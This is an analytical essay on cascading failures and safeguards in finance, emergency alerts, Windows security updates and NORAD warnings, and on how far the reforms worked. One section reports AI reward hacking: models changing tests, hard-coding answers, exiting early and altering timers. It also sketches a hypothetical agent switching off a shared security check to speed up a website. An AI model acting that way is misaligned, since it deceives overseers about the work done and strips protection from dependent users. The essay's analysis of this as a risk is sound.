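The figure of 693 random failures is based on the assumption that errors are equally likely everywhere, which is rarely true. People build access points with wide reach because they want to use them often. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out new files many times a day, while an ordinary office computer might go weeks without anyone changing its settings. Any action can go wrong, so the places with the most actions have the most opportunities for error.

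The next table keeps the 1,000 nodes and the single hub but changes the share of errors that land on the hub.

| Share of errors that hit the hub | Errors for an even chance of a hit | Errors for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (all nodes equally likely) | 693 | 2,302 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

Organisations know that their hubs matter and usually check changes there more carefully, which reduces faults. Suppose a hub receives 100 changes a day, of which one in 10,000 is faulty, and an ordinary computer receives one change a day, of which one in 100 is faulty. Both average one fault every 100 days, so the hub's checks, though a hundred times better, only make up for its extra traffic. A fault at the hub also reaches every node that depends on it.

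Natural hazards are also uneven. Motter and Lai noted that people have crowded transport, communication and financial centres into earthquake zones such as the Pacific Rim. Errors may also not be independent, for instance when copies of one AI model make the same mistake. Seven such errors could then be one error repeated seven times, and the table would no longer apply.

### Optimizing hard within one episode

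A myopic agent, whose aims end with its current task, is an intermediate case between a random error and a patient attacker. Like the attacker, it searches for a way to reach its aim, but its aim is a high score rather than damage.

AI developers and outside evaluators documented many examples of this in 2025 and 2026 under the name *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Some models, asked to write code that would pass a set of tests, changed the tests or wrote code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. Others ended the program early in a way that the scoring software counted as a success. Models asked to make a program faster sometimes altered the timer. All of these tricks raise the score before the episode ends, so they can be explained without a long-term goal, though they do not rule one out.

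Training can make a behavior common after a model first hits on it by chance. Suppose a model happens to exploit a flaw in its scoring software in one attempt out of 1,000. Over 10,000 attempts, it will almost certainly do so at least once. If the exploit scores better than doing the task as intended, training makes it more likely next time. If, for illustration, each round of training doubles the odds, the exploit appears in about half of all attempts after ten rounds and in 99.9% after twenty. Random failures don't become better aimed in this way, since the 693rd is no more likely to hit the hub than the first. A capable model can also search for an exploit within a single episode by trying something, reading the error message and trying again.

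A reward-hacking AI exploits flaws that raise its score. These are usually not the flaws an attacker would use to do the most harm, so most reward hacks produce a false result but no cascade. Unlike an attacker, the AI also has no reason to wait past the end of the episode for the target system to become weaker.

An optimizing agent is more likely than a random error to disable a critical component when doing so raises the agent's score. Suppose an operator asks an agent to make a website respond faster and lets it change the site's settings. If a shared security check slows every request, switching it off may be the quickest way to succeed, but every service that relies on the check would lose its protection. A random error would switch off that check only by chance. The agent would find it because it is central, much as Motter and Lai's attacker looked for the node with the heaviest load.

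A safeguard's record against random errors is a poor guide to how well it will restrain an optimizer. A check that catches 999 of every 1,000 random errors may stop almost none of a trained system's unwanted actions if training rewarded the kind that gets through.

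## The reforms that followed, and whether they worked

Most of the safeguards that regulators and companies introduced after the four accidents were meant to catch errors, not to stop opponents. Later errors have tested several of them. The table lists the main changes and the factor each mainly affects.

| Change | Main factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits at US brokers (2010) | Permission | Binding |
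| Ban on stub quotes (2010) | Harm per trade | Binding |
| Pauses, later price bands, for single shares (from 2010) | Rate, time to halt | Binding |
| Lower thresholds for market-wide pauses (2012) | Time to halt | Binding |
| Regulation SCI, on exchanges' technology (proposed 2013) | Chance of a latent fault | Binding, but not on most brokers |
| Second approval for Hawaii's alerts (2018) | Permission | The agency's own rule |
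| Ready-made correction for Hawaii's alerts (2018) | Time to halt | The agency's own rule |
| Reports of false alerts to the FCC (2018) | None directly | Binding on broadcasters and cable companies |
| Gradual release of Windows security updates (announced 2024) | Reach | A condition of a Microsoft programme |
| Security software outside the Windows kernel (unfinished) | Permission | Voluntary |

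### Limits inside the firm

A pre-trade limit is a check that a broker's software makes before an order leaves the firm. One kind blocks any single order above, say, $10 million. Another keeps a running total and blocks the next order if it would push the total past a ceiling. Knight needed the second kind, because its orders were individually small but there were too many of them.

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, which requires such controls, in November 2010, 21 months before Knight's accident. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, brokers must guard against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Knight therefore failed to follow a rule that was already in force.

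Brokers set their own limits under this rule and largely judged their own compliance. A broker's chief executive had to certify each year that its controls met the rule. Knight certified only that it had "processes" in place to comply, which the SEC treated as a separate violation. But the SEC did not make that finding until October 2013, 14 months after the loss, in its first case under the rule.

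In March 2013 the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, which it later adopted. The regulation requires exchanges and certain other market operators to have policies for designing, testing, maintaining and monitoring their systems. Knight's missed server and untested old code were failures in these areas. But WilmerHale noted that the proposal would cover a broker only if it ran a trading venue above a certain size.

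#### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A British case shows how much depends on the limits a firm chooses. On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader in Citigroup's London office meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed that value into the field for the number of units. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, traced what happened next. The figures in the table come from its *Final Notice* (2024).

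| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped in the order-entry system | $248 billion |
| Stopped on arrival in the trading system | $7 billion |
| Sent to a selling algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Traders could override the *soft blocks* in Citigroup's order-entry system but not the *hard blocks*. The basket produced 711 alerts, including 65 hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). (This second regulator supervises the financial soundness of large British firms.) The alerts appeared in a window that showed 18 lines at a time, and a trader could dismiss the soft ones without scrolling down. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a confirmation that gave the remaining total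 of about $196 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had capped the total value of a basket with a hard limit since May 2013, but London had no such limit. London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock. A $444 billion basket spread evenly over 349 stocks comes to about $1.3 billion each, so the average order would have passed. Citigroup later lowered the limit on each stock to $250 million.

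The algorithm reduced the damage by spreading its sales over the rest of the day, as it was designed to do. It had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 14 minutes after entering it. That was 0.3% of the amount entered, but 24 times the amount intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

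Citigroup's monitoring staff did not help end the error. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out most of the alerts it received. That team e-mailed a warning about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The ignored alerts resemble the 97 e-mails at Knight, but Citigroup also had automatic blocks that worked without anyone reading a message.

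Citigroup was also subject to binding rules. The PRA had repeatedly criticised its trading controls from 2018 onward, yet London still had no basket limit when the error occurred. The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, described the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

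### Price bands for single shares

A pre-trade limit works only at the firm that has it. After the flash crash, US regulators and exchanges also introduced limits that apply whichever firm makes the error. They started in 2010 by pausing trading in single shares whose prices moved too fast, and by banning stub quotes, which meant market makers had to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best price. Some changes came before the joint inquiry's full report appeared that October. In a statement from the SEC (2010), the heads of the two regulators said the report had reaffirmed the importance of steps they had already taken.

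In April 2011 the exchanges filed a more precise plan, called *limit up-limit down*, to replace the single-share pauses. According to a 2026 SEC order, the plan is meant to prevent trades in individual stocks outside specified price bands. Stansberry Research's *A Case of Mistakenly Tripped 'Circuit Breakers'* (2024) explains that the bands depend on prices in the preceding five minutes. A central processor calculates the bands and sends them to every exchange.

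If a share has averaged $40 and its band is 5% on each side, it can trade only between $38 and $42. An investor selling at the best available price might get $38, but not the one cent that some Accenture shares sold for in 2010. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and the other exchanges must stop too. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading on its own, and orders could still go to other exchanges.

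The bands limit how fast a price can fall more than how far, because they move with the price. Five successive falls of 5% would take the $40 share to about $31.

#### The mass pauses of August 24, 2015

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) called August 24, 2015 the first true opportunity to judge the reforms. Most of the trouble that morning was in *exchange-traded funds*, which hold baskets of securities and whose shares investors buy and sell on an exchange. Novick, De Jesus and their colleagues worked for BlackRock, an investment firm that manages many of these funds.

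Investors were worried about China's economy. Before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., SPY had fallen more than 5% and the E-mini had reached its 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Safeguards against steep falls delayed the start of trading on the New York Stock Exchange for nearly half of the securities held by funds like SPY, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

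Dealers normally use the prices of a fund's holdings to work out what the fund is worth. Many holdings were not trading, so dealers had much less information for valuing the funds, and fund prices dropped rapidly. The drops set off trading pauses. There were 1,278 pauses that day, and Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported an estimate that exchange-traded funds accounted for about 85% of them. The SEC's chair said some funds appeared to have traded far below the value of their holdings.

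A safeguard for individual shares had therefore helped set off another safeguard hundreds of times. Perrow had warned about this kind of interaction between safety devices. The SEC's study also found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

The delayed openings on the New York Stock Exchange cannot explain everything, because a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, and its holdings trade mainly on Nasdaq. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses to a jump in trading volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity, much as in 2010. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Price bands can block the most extreme trades, but they do not replace lost liquidity.

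### The market-wide halts of March 2020

The US market-wide circuit breaker dates from 1988, the year after the October 1987 crash. It halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020). In 2012 the exchanges lowered its thresholds and tied them to the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

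The Dow's fall on May 6, 2010 was too small to trigger the old rule, but a similar fall in the S&P 500 would now halt the market.

The new thresholds halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) lists the times and closing figures.

| Date | Halt began (Eastern) | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
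|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. That does not count against the circuit breaker, because investors were reacting to real bad news, which a pause could not change. The halts tested whether thousands of shares would stop trading together and resume in good order.

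More than 9,000 symbols stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The working group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group's members were exchanges and the brokerage regulator FINRA, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so the people who ran the system were also judging it.

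The group's timeline shows a weak point in the link between shares and futures, through which the flash crash had spread. CME, the futures exchange, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff joined a conference call, heard that the threshold had been reached, and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Around 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during these delays. This did little visible harm in 2020, but a minute would have been a long delay in the flash crash.

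CME changed two rules that October. After a market-wide halt, share-index futures now reopen five minutes before the shares do, which gives traders a price to start from. CME also widened the overnight limit on the futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first threshold for halting shares.

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it and so trigger it. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020 and that selling pressure eased afterwards. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the price falls were large and appeared to accelerate toward the threshold for a halt.

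Acceleration alone is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market that falls 7% within minutes may be accelerating anyway. The evidence that the halts helped is also limited, because there were only four, all within ten days, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

### When the safeguard was the fault

On June 3, 2024, the processor that supplies price bands for shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange sent out wrong ones. The exchange mistakenly paused trading in about 40 stocks, and displayed prices showed falls of 99% in companies including Berkshire Hathaway, Fortune (2024) reported. The processor's operator, the Consolidated Tape Association, said a new software release might have caused the fault.

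The operator recovered after about 45 minutes by switching to a second data centre that was still running the previous version, according to its notice in The Stack. Knight had also tried a rollback, but the operator's returned to sound software that was already running. Fortune (2024) reported the next day that the exchange had cancelled the erroneous Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30 a share.

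Shared bands keep orders from moving to an exchange with looser rules. They also make every exchange depend on the processor, where one bad software release can stop trading in the same shares on all of them. Regulation SCI covers such processors, so the organisation where the error happened was already bound by a rule about testing its software.

#### Bands for the night

Regulators have since had to extend the bands to new hours. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026), the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays on April 10, 2026, having already approved similar plans from two other exchanges. Few people trade at 3 a.m., so the order book will probably be thin and one large mistaken order could move a price a long way.

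The existing price bands apply only during the regular trading day. In 2026 the SEC approved temporary bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges behind the limit up-limit down (LULD) plan will collect data on overnight trading and use it to propose new protections. They expected the longer trading hours to begin on December 6, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026).

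According to PolicyRisk, Nasdaq will also reject any order in its overnight session priced more than 10% or 50 cents, whichever is greater, from a reference price. For a $40 share the margin is $4, and for a $3 share it is 50 cents. This limit would not block an order for far too many shares at a plausible price, so brokers still need their own limits on order size.

### Alerts: rules for the carriers, advice for the senders

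Hawaii's agency changed its procedures within weeks. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on behalf of the FCC that two people in Hawaii now had to approve every test and every live alert. Including tests made sense because the officer had found the live alert on the same menu as the test. The ready-made correction shortens the time it takes to stop a false alert, so it would still help if both people made the same mistake.

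A second approval shortens the warning time in a real attack. If it takes 30 seconds and a missile is 12 minutes away, people lose about 4% of the time they have to find shelter. This loss is easier to estimate than the benefit, because when an officer stops a colleague's mistake, there is no false alert to count.

The FCC then adopted two binding rules in July 2018, described in NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*. Broadcasters, cable companies and others that carry emergency alerts must tell the FCC within 24 hours of learning that they have transmitted a false alert. Their equipment must also reject alerts with an invalid digital signature or an expiry time outside the permitted limits.

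Neither rule would have shortened the Hawaii accident. The alert came from an authorised sender, so it would have passed a signature check, and the agency corrected it long before a 24-hour deadline. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly objected that the reporting duty burdened companies that had done nothing wrong.

His objection is fair about Hawaii, but the duty can still help the FCC learn about errors that get less attention, such as a county's mistaken weather warning. It will miss some of them because it applies only when a company actually knows that an alert was false, a condition O'Rielly had asked for.

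The FCC also tried to influence the agencies that write alerts. In *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2018), it proposed that each state's alert plan include procedures for preventing false alerts and for correcting them over the same systems. Under the proposal, state and local agencies could still decide whether to supply these procedures. The FCC also asked whether it should oversee the procedures itself or leave that to FEMA or the senders.

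The inspector general concluded in November 2018 that FEMA had limited responsibility for sending and cancelling state and local alerts. FEMA recommended that suppliers let users preview and cancel messages in agencies' alert software, but did not require it. Hawaii's software had not shown the officer a preview. Three US senators proposed legislation to define the federal role during a false missile alert.

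Official tests of the alert network mostly measure its reach. Fowlkes testified that in the nationwide test of September 2017, more than 95% of participants received the message and nearly 92% passed it on. These are good results for a real emergency, but a false alert would spread just as well. Another FCC rule limited reach by requiring wireless companies to keep alerts within a tenth of a mile of the target area by November 30, 2019. This would contain a mistaken warning sent to one neighbourhood, but not one sent to a whole state.

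### Windows security software after CrowdStrike

Microsoft led the industry's response to the CrowdStrike outage. One part of its Windows Resiliency Initiative, announced in November 2024, is meant to limit how many computers a faulty update can reach. Microsoft said that security companies in its partner programme would have to release all product updates to one group of computers after another and watch for problems. That includes content files, which CrowdStrike had left out of its staged releases.

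This is a condition of a private programme, and no public regulator enforces it. Microsoft has some power over its roughly 100 partners because their products depend on Windows. But it also sells its own security product, so punishing a competitor could look self-interested.

The more ambitious part would move security software out of the kernel, so that a crash in it need not halt the whole computer. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised to give selected partners a private preview of the necessary tools that July. Geller (2026) reported in March that the project was still at an early stage and that customers might not see results for years. Microsoft had given no date for publishing the new interfaces, and about a dozen companies were working closely with it under confidentiality agreements.

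The work is slow partly because kernel access has security advantages. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows, told Geller that a kernel program can detect a new process and stop it before it does anything, while an ordinary program can detect it only afterwards, when a short-lived malicious process might already have finished. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, pointed out that software outside the kernel has no more power than the malware it is meant to stop, so the malware has an equal chance of disabling it.

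Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, one of Microsoft's partners, expected some software to stay in the kernel and some to run outside it. He thought the 2024 outage would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's process had run outside the kernel. Until that software moves out, a fault in one company's kernel software can still halt a computer, and gradual release has to limit how many computers the fault reaches. The cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 showed that gradual release can miss a fault that appears only under conditions that arise later.

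Microsoft has made more progress on repair. Its Quick Machine Recovery feature can download a fix to computers that fail to start, which might have spared technicians many visits in 2024. According to Microsoft's *Windows Resiliency Initiative*, the feature is off by default in the Pro and Enterprise editions. Businesses use those editions, so many of the organisations most exposed to another such outage would need an administrator to turn it on in advance. CRN's *Microsoft Ignite 2025* (2025) reported that a tool for managing recovery remotely became generally available in November 2025.

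Congress held a hearing on the outage in September 2024, but the pressure for change has come mainly from customers and Microsoft. Geller suggested that the market could push security products out of the kernel. The widely used cybersecurity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, might recommend products that run outside the kernel, and insurers might offer lower premiums to customers who use them, though neither step would oblige a security company to change anything.

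### Why markets got binding limits

Part of the explanation is that the SEC already supervised the exchanges and could approve one plan that applied to all of them. The plan was also practical to enforce, because every trade has to take place on some venue, and the venue's software can refuse the trade. CrowdStrike sent its files straight to its customers' computers, with no public body in between. A rule for alerts could be enforced at FEMA's gateway, which passes them on, but FEMA uses the gateway to check who the sender is.

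Markets also have a convenient measure of trouble in prices. A computer can detect a 7% fall on any exchange without knowing why it happened. Nothing about a content file is so easy to measure. CrowdStrike's faulty file had the format its specification allowed, and a size limit would not have stopped it. A regulator could set a threshold for the number of computers that stop responding after an update, but someone would first have to release the update to a few machines and wait.

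Stopping also does less harm in a market. Investors lose some minutes of trading to a mistaken pause, and exchanges can later cancel trades made at absurd prices. A hard limit that blocked a genuine missile warning could lead to deaths, and one that delayed protection against a new attack could let intruders in. These risks are a good reason to allow exceptions for emergencies, but a weaker reason to have no limit on routine updates, where a few hours' delay probably matters much less.

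The parties' interests also differed. Trading firms deal with each other all day, so each has reason to want limits on the others' mistakes. When a software company releases a bad update, its customers bear most of the cost, and contracts like Delta's with CrowdStrike may limit how much they can recover.

Still, a rule's legal force seems to matter less than whether software enforces it when the action happens. Knight and Citigroup were both subject to binding rules, but each firm had to build its own controls and had left out the one it needed. Firms have no such choice with price bands and market-wide halts, because the trading venue applies the same published limits to everyone. Like the broker rules, Microsoft's requirement for gradual updates relies on companies to comply. As Microsoft has described it, the requirement does not make Windows refuse a file that a security company sends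 to every computer at once.

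## Whether the recoveries show resilience or luck

A recovery shows *resilience* if it came from capacities that existed before the accident and would work again, and *luck* if it depended on conditions that nobody controlled. Most real recoveries need some of both. A system that recovered by luck needs reform more urgently than one whose safeguards worked, but the two can look the same afterwards.

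If the same accident happened to the same organisation 100 times, on different dates and under different conditions, 95 good outcomes would show that the organisation was resilient, while only 20 would mean that the real recovery was lucky. Nobody can run this experiment, but an investigator can imagine changing one condition at a time and ask what would probably have happened.

### What the four recoveries depended on

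| Case | Designed beforehand | Improvised | Outside help | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | The five-second futures pause | Cancelling share trades beyond a threshold chosen afterwards | Buyers who returned | No news that justified the fall; over an hour until the close |
| Knight | Nothing that worked in time | The search for the cause | $400 million from six investors | Investors with cash to spare; a weekend close at hand |
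| Hawaii | Cancelling the alert | Phone calls, social media posts, a correction written from scratch | Advice from FEMA | No real missile launch that morning |
| CrowdStrike | Replacing the file from the company's servers | Repairing computers by hand | Customers' own technicians | A fault that left the files on the disk intact |

The futures pause passes the test most clearly, because CME had set its rules in advance and it triggered automatically. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, testified five days after the crash that individual shares had no such mechanism and kept falling for minutes while the E-mini recovered. This comparison suggests the pause helped, but it comes from the exchange that built the pause, and many individual shares had fewer buyers to begin with.

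A pause in trading does not guarantee that anyone will buy. Duffy reported that several firms started buying when prices were at their lowest, but they probably would have hesitated if a large bank had failed at 2:40 that afternoon. The trading halts of March 2020 could not stop a fall driven by real bad news.

The time of day also helped. If the sale had started at 3:45 p.m. instead of 2:32 and gone the same way, the low would have come at about 3:58, two minutes before the close. Funds and lenders value many holdings at closing prices, so absurd prices could have affected them overnight. By Duffy's account, a 10% fall could trigger the market-wide circuit breaker earlier in the day, so a crash before lunch only slightly deeper than that of May 6 would have halted shares and, under CME's rules, the futures with them. It is unclear whether a halt would have been better, since it stops both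 panicked sellers and the buyers who bring prices back.

Knight's survival as a business was mostly luck. It negotiated the $400 million after the loss rather than drawing on emergency funding arranged beforehand. In the autumn of 2008, when many financial firms were short of cash, Knight might not have found a rescuer after the same loss. The rescue did not fully cover the actual loss, which would have doubled if the router had run for another 45 minutes at the same rate.

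The market recovered from Knight's error, but Knight lost its independence within a year. The market was resilient because it had enough other brokers to take Knight's customers' orders. Part of this resilience came at Knight's expense, since the SEC refused to cancel most of the trades, which kept the loss inside the firm. The market might have fared much worse if several brokers had run the same faulty router.

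In Hawaii, Pacific Command confirmed to the agency's director within three minutes of the alert that there was no missile. Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* did not count the episode among nuclear close calls, which seems right, because the alert went to the public and not to anyone who could launch a weapon. But if North Korea had been testing a missile at 8:07, Pacific Command might have needed much longer to rule out an attack. The agency would then have had to decide whether to cancel a warning that could be true.

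CrowdStrike's customers repaired their computers using technicians they already employed and Windows' existing safe mode, which would work again, if slowly. They were also lucky that the fault crashed computers without damaging the files on them, so deleting one file was enough. If a rule had made the software destroy essential parts of Windows, customers might have had to reinstall Windows on each computer and restore its data from a backup, if they had one.

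### How people interpret a near miss

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) asks how organisations learn from very few events. An organisation can study an event in more detail and from more points of view. It can also simulate events that nearly happened, as in the changed conditions for the four cases, though nobody can check the result. The paper also describes a tension between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. For example, the first official explanation of Hawaii's alert, that someone pressed the wrong button, was simple but probably mistaken.

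A *near miss* is an event in which people had good reason to expect a disaster but escaped it by chance. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that managers learn little from such events because they count them as successes and feel safer. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found, in a paper quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimate the next danger and make riskier decisions.

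The effect of a near miss depends on what people notice about it. According to Dillon, in *Close encounters*, a homeowner whose house escaped a hurricane is less likely to prepare for the next one if the escape seems to show that the house is safe, but more likely to prepare if a tree just missed the roof. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. These terms describe how people see an event, so a "resilient" near miss may have been pure luck.

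Not every study finds that people become careless. In research Dillon cites, people in South Carolina evacuated for a 1996 hurricane that missed them, and this played only a minor part in their decisions about a second hurricane that year. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal*, based on 298 online respondents, found that a person's general tendency to see near misses as reassuring or alarming helped predict how they responded to a disaster scenario.

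It can be reasonable to feel slightly safer after a narrow escape. Suppose a safeguard is equally likely to be good, with a 1% chance of failing, or poor, with a 30% chance. Its overall chance of failing is 15.5%. If it works once, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 59%, and the chance that it fails next time falls to 13%. One success therefore justifies only slight reassurance, and none if an investigation finds that the safeguard did nothing and a change in wind direction prevented the accident.

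### The false warnings at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run by the United States and Canada, watches for attacks on the continent. Its computers produced several false warnings of a Soviet missile attack in 1979 and 1980. Scott Sagan, a professor at Stanford University, later used these warnings to argue that officials were too optimistic about nuclear safety.

On November 9, 1979, a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on screens at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, reports that ten fighter aircraft took off in response, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard.

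Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memo published in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received satellite and radar data directly, noticed that it showed no attack. Officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Brown admitted to "real concern" about the errors but was considerably reassured by the outcome, and he told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade dangerously. He also wrote that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had made a recurrence impossible.

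Seven months later, a different fault caused another false warning of an attack, which Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m., SAC's screens showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later, more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual and had no way to see what their computers were sending.

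All the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts saw different attacks. But the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officers to make sure everyone knew this, and the procedure for such conferences included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. The plane took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. On June 6, NORAD reran its system to find the fault and sent out false warnings again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time.

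In the best-known story from these months, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned from another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dated this to November 9, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3. June seems more likely because that month's alert began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty chip produced numbers full of 2s.

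The direct lines from the sensors are good evidence of resilience, because engineers had built them beforehand and they exposed the false data on all three days. The absence of a crisis was luck. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argued that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if political tension had been high or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. Such tests did cause alarm. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski about a real Soviet launch on the night before March 15, 1980, in which one missile's range of possible paths included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. A test and a computer fault were very unlikely to fall within the same few minutes. A political crisis is more worrying because it can last for weeks, which makes a fault during one much more likely.

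Officials differed on how close the warnings came to causing harm. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alerts had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, GAO, concluded that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In testimony four years later, GAO said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, since a bomber can take off too early without starting a war.

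Sagan also thought defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly. There is some support for this, since NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 and was refused for lack of funds. But NORAD did learn. It launched no fighters in June 1980, and afterwards it changed the format of its line checks, gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and built a separate test centre. Brown also changed his mind, and warned Carter that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert. He was right, because GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

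### What four survivals can prove

None of the four cascades in finance, public warning and computer security ended in catastrophe, if that means lasting harm on a national scale. Let p be the chance that a cascade of this kind does. If p is the same each time and the cascades are independent, the chance of getting through four without a catastrophe is (1 − p)⁴. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

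(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four good outcomes are therefore compatible with a catastrophe in every second cascade. More cases lower the bound, but slowly.

| Cascades without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the chance per cascade |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Knight's shareholders might count the end of their firm's independence as one, and one catastrophe in four cases would raise the bound to 75%.

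Even the 53% figure may be too favorable to the systems, because the formula assumes a random sample, and these well-known cases were chosen after their outcomes were known. A list of only the accidents that people recovered from will contain no catastrophes, however common catastrophes are. Selection can also work in the other direction, since famous accidents are usually worse than ordinary ones, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

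A very large catastrophe might also leave no comparable record. Suppose 100 civilisations each go through four cascades, each with a 30% chance of destroying the civilisation. About 24 would survive all four. Historians in those 24 would see only recoveries, although each civilisation had about a 76% chance of being destroyed. This argument applies to nuclear war but not to smaller disasters. If a software update had killed thousands of hospital patients, there would be plenty of records.

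### The failures that people contain every day

Optimists can fairly reply that four famous accidents are the wrong sample. Brokers' software rejects mistaken orders and engineers withdraw faulty updates every day, and hardly anyone hears about it. If researchers counted these as successes, the bound would be far lower. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes the same small, harmless failures as near misses that people wrongly ignore. Each reading could be right for some failures, depending on what stopped them.

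NORAD is a rare case with published counts. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 about signals that might have been a threat. Four alerts led to a conference of senior officers. GAO lists a fifth, on June 6, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places it at a lower level. No alert had ever led to the final type of conference, which includes the president.

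If each of the 147 possible threats counts as a trial, the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per trial falls from 53% to 2%. But at 98 such signals a year, a 2% chance each time would leave only about a 14% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe.

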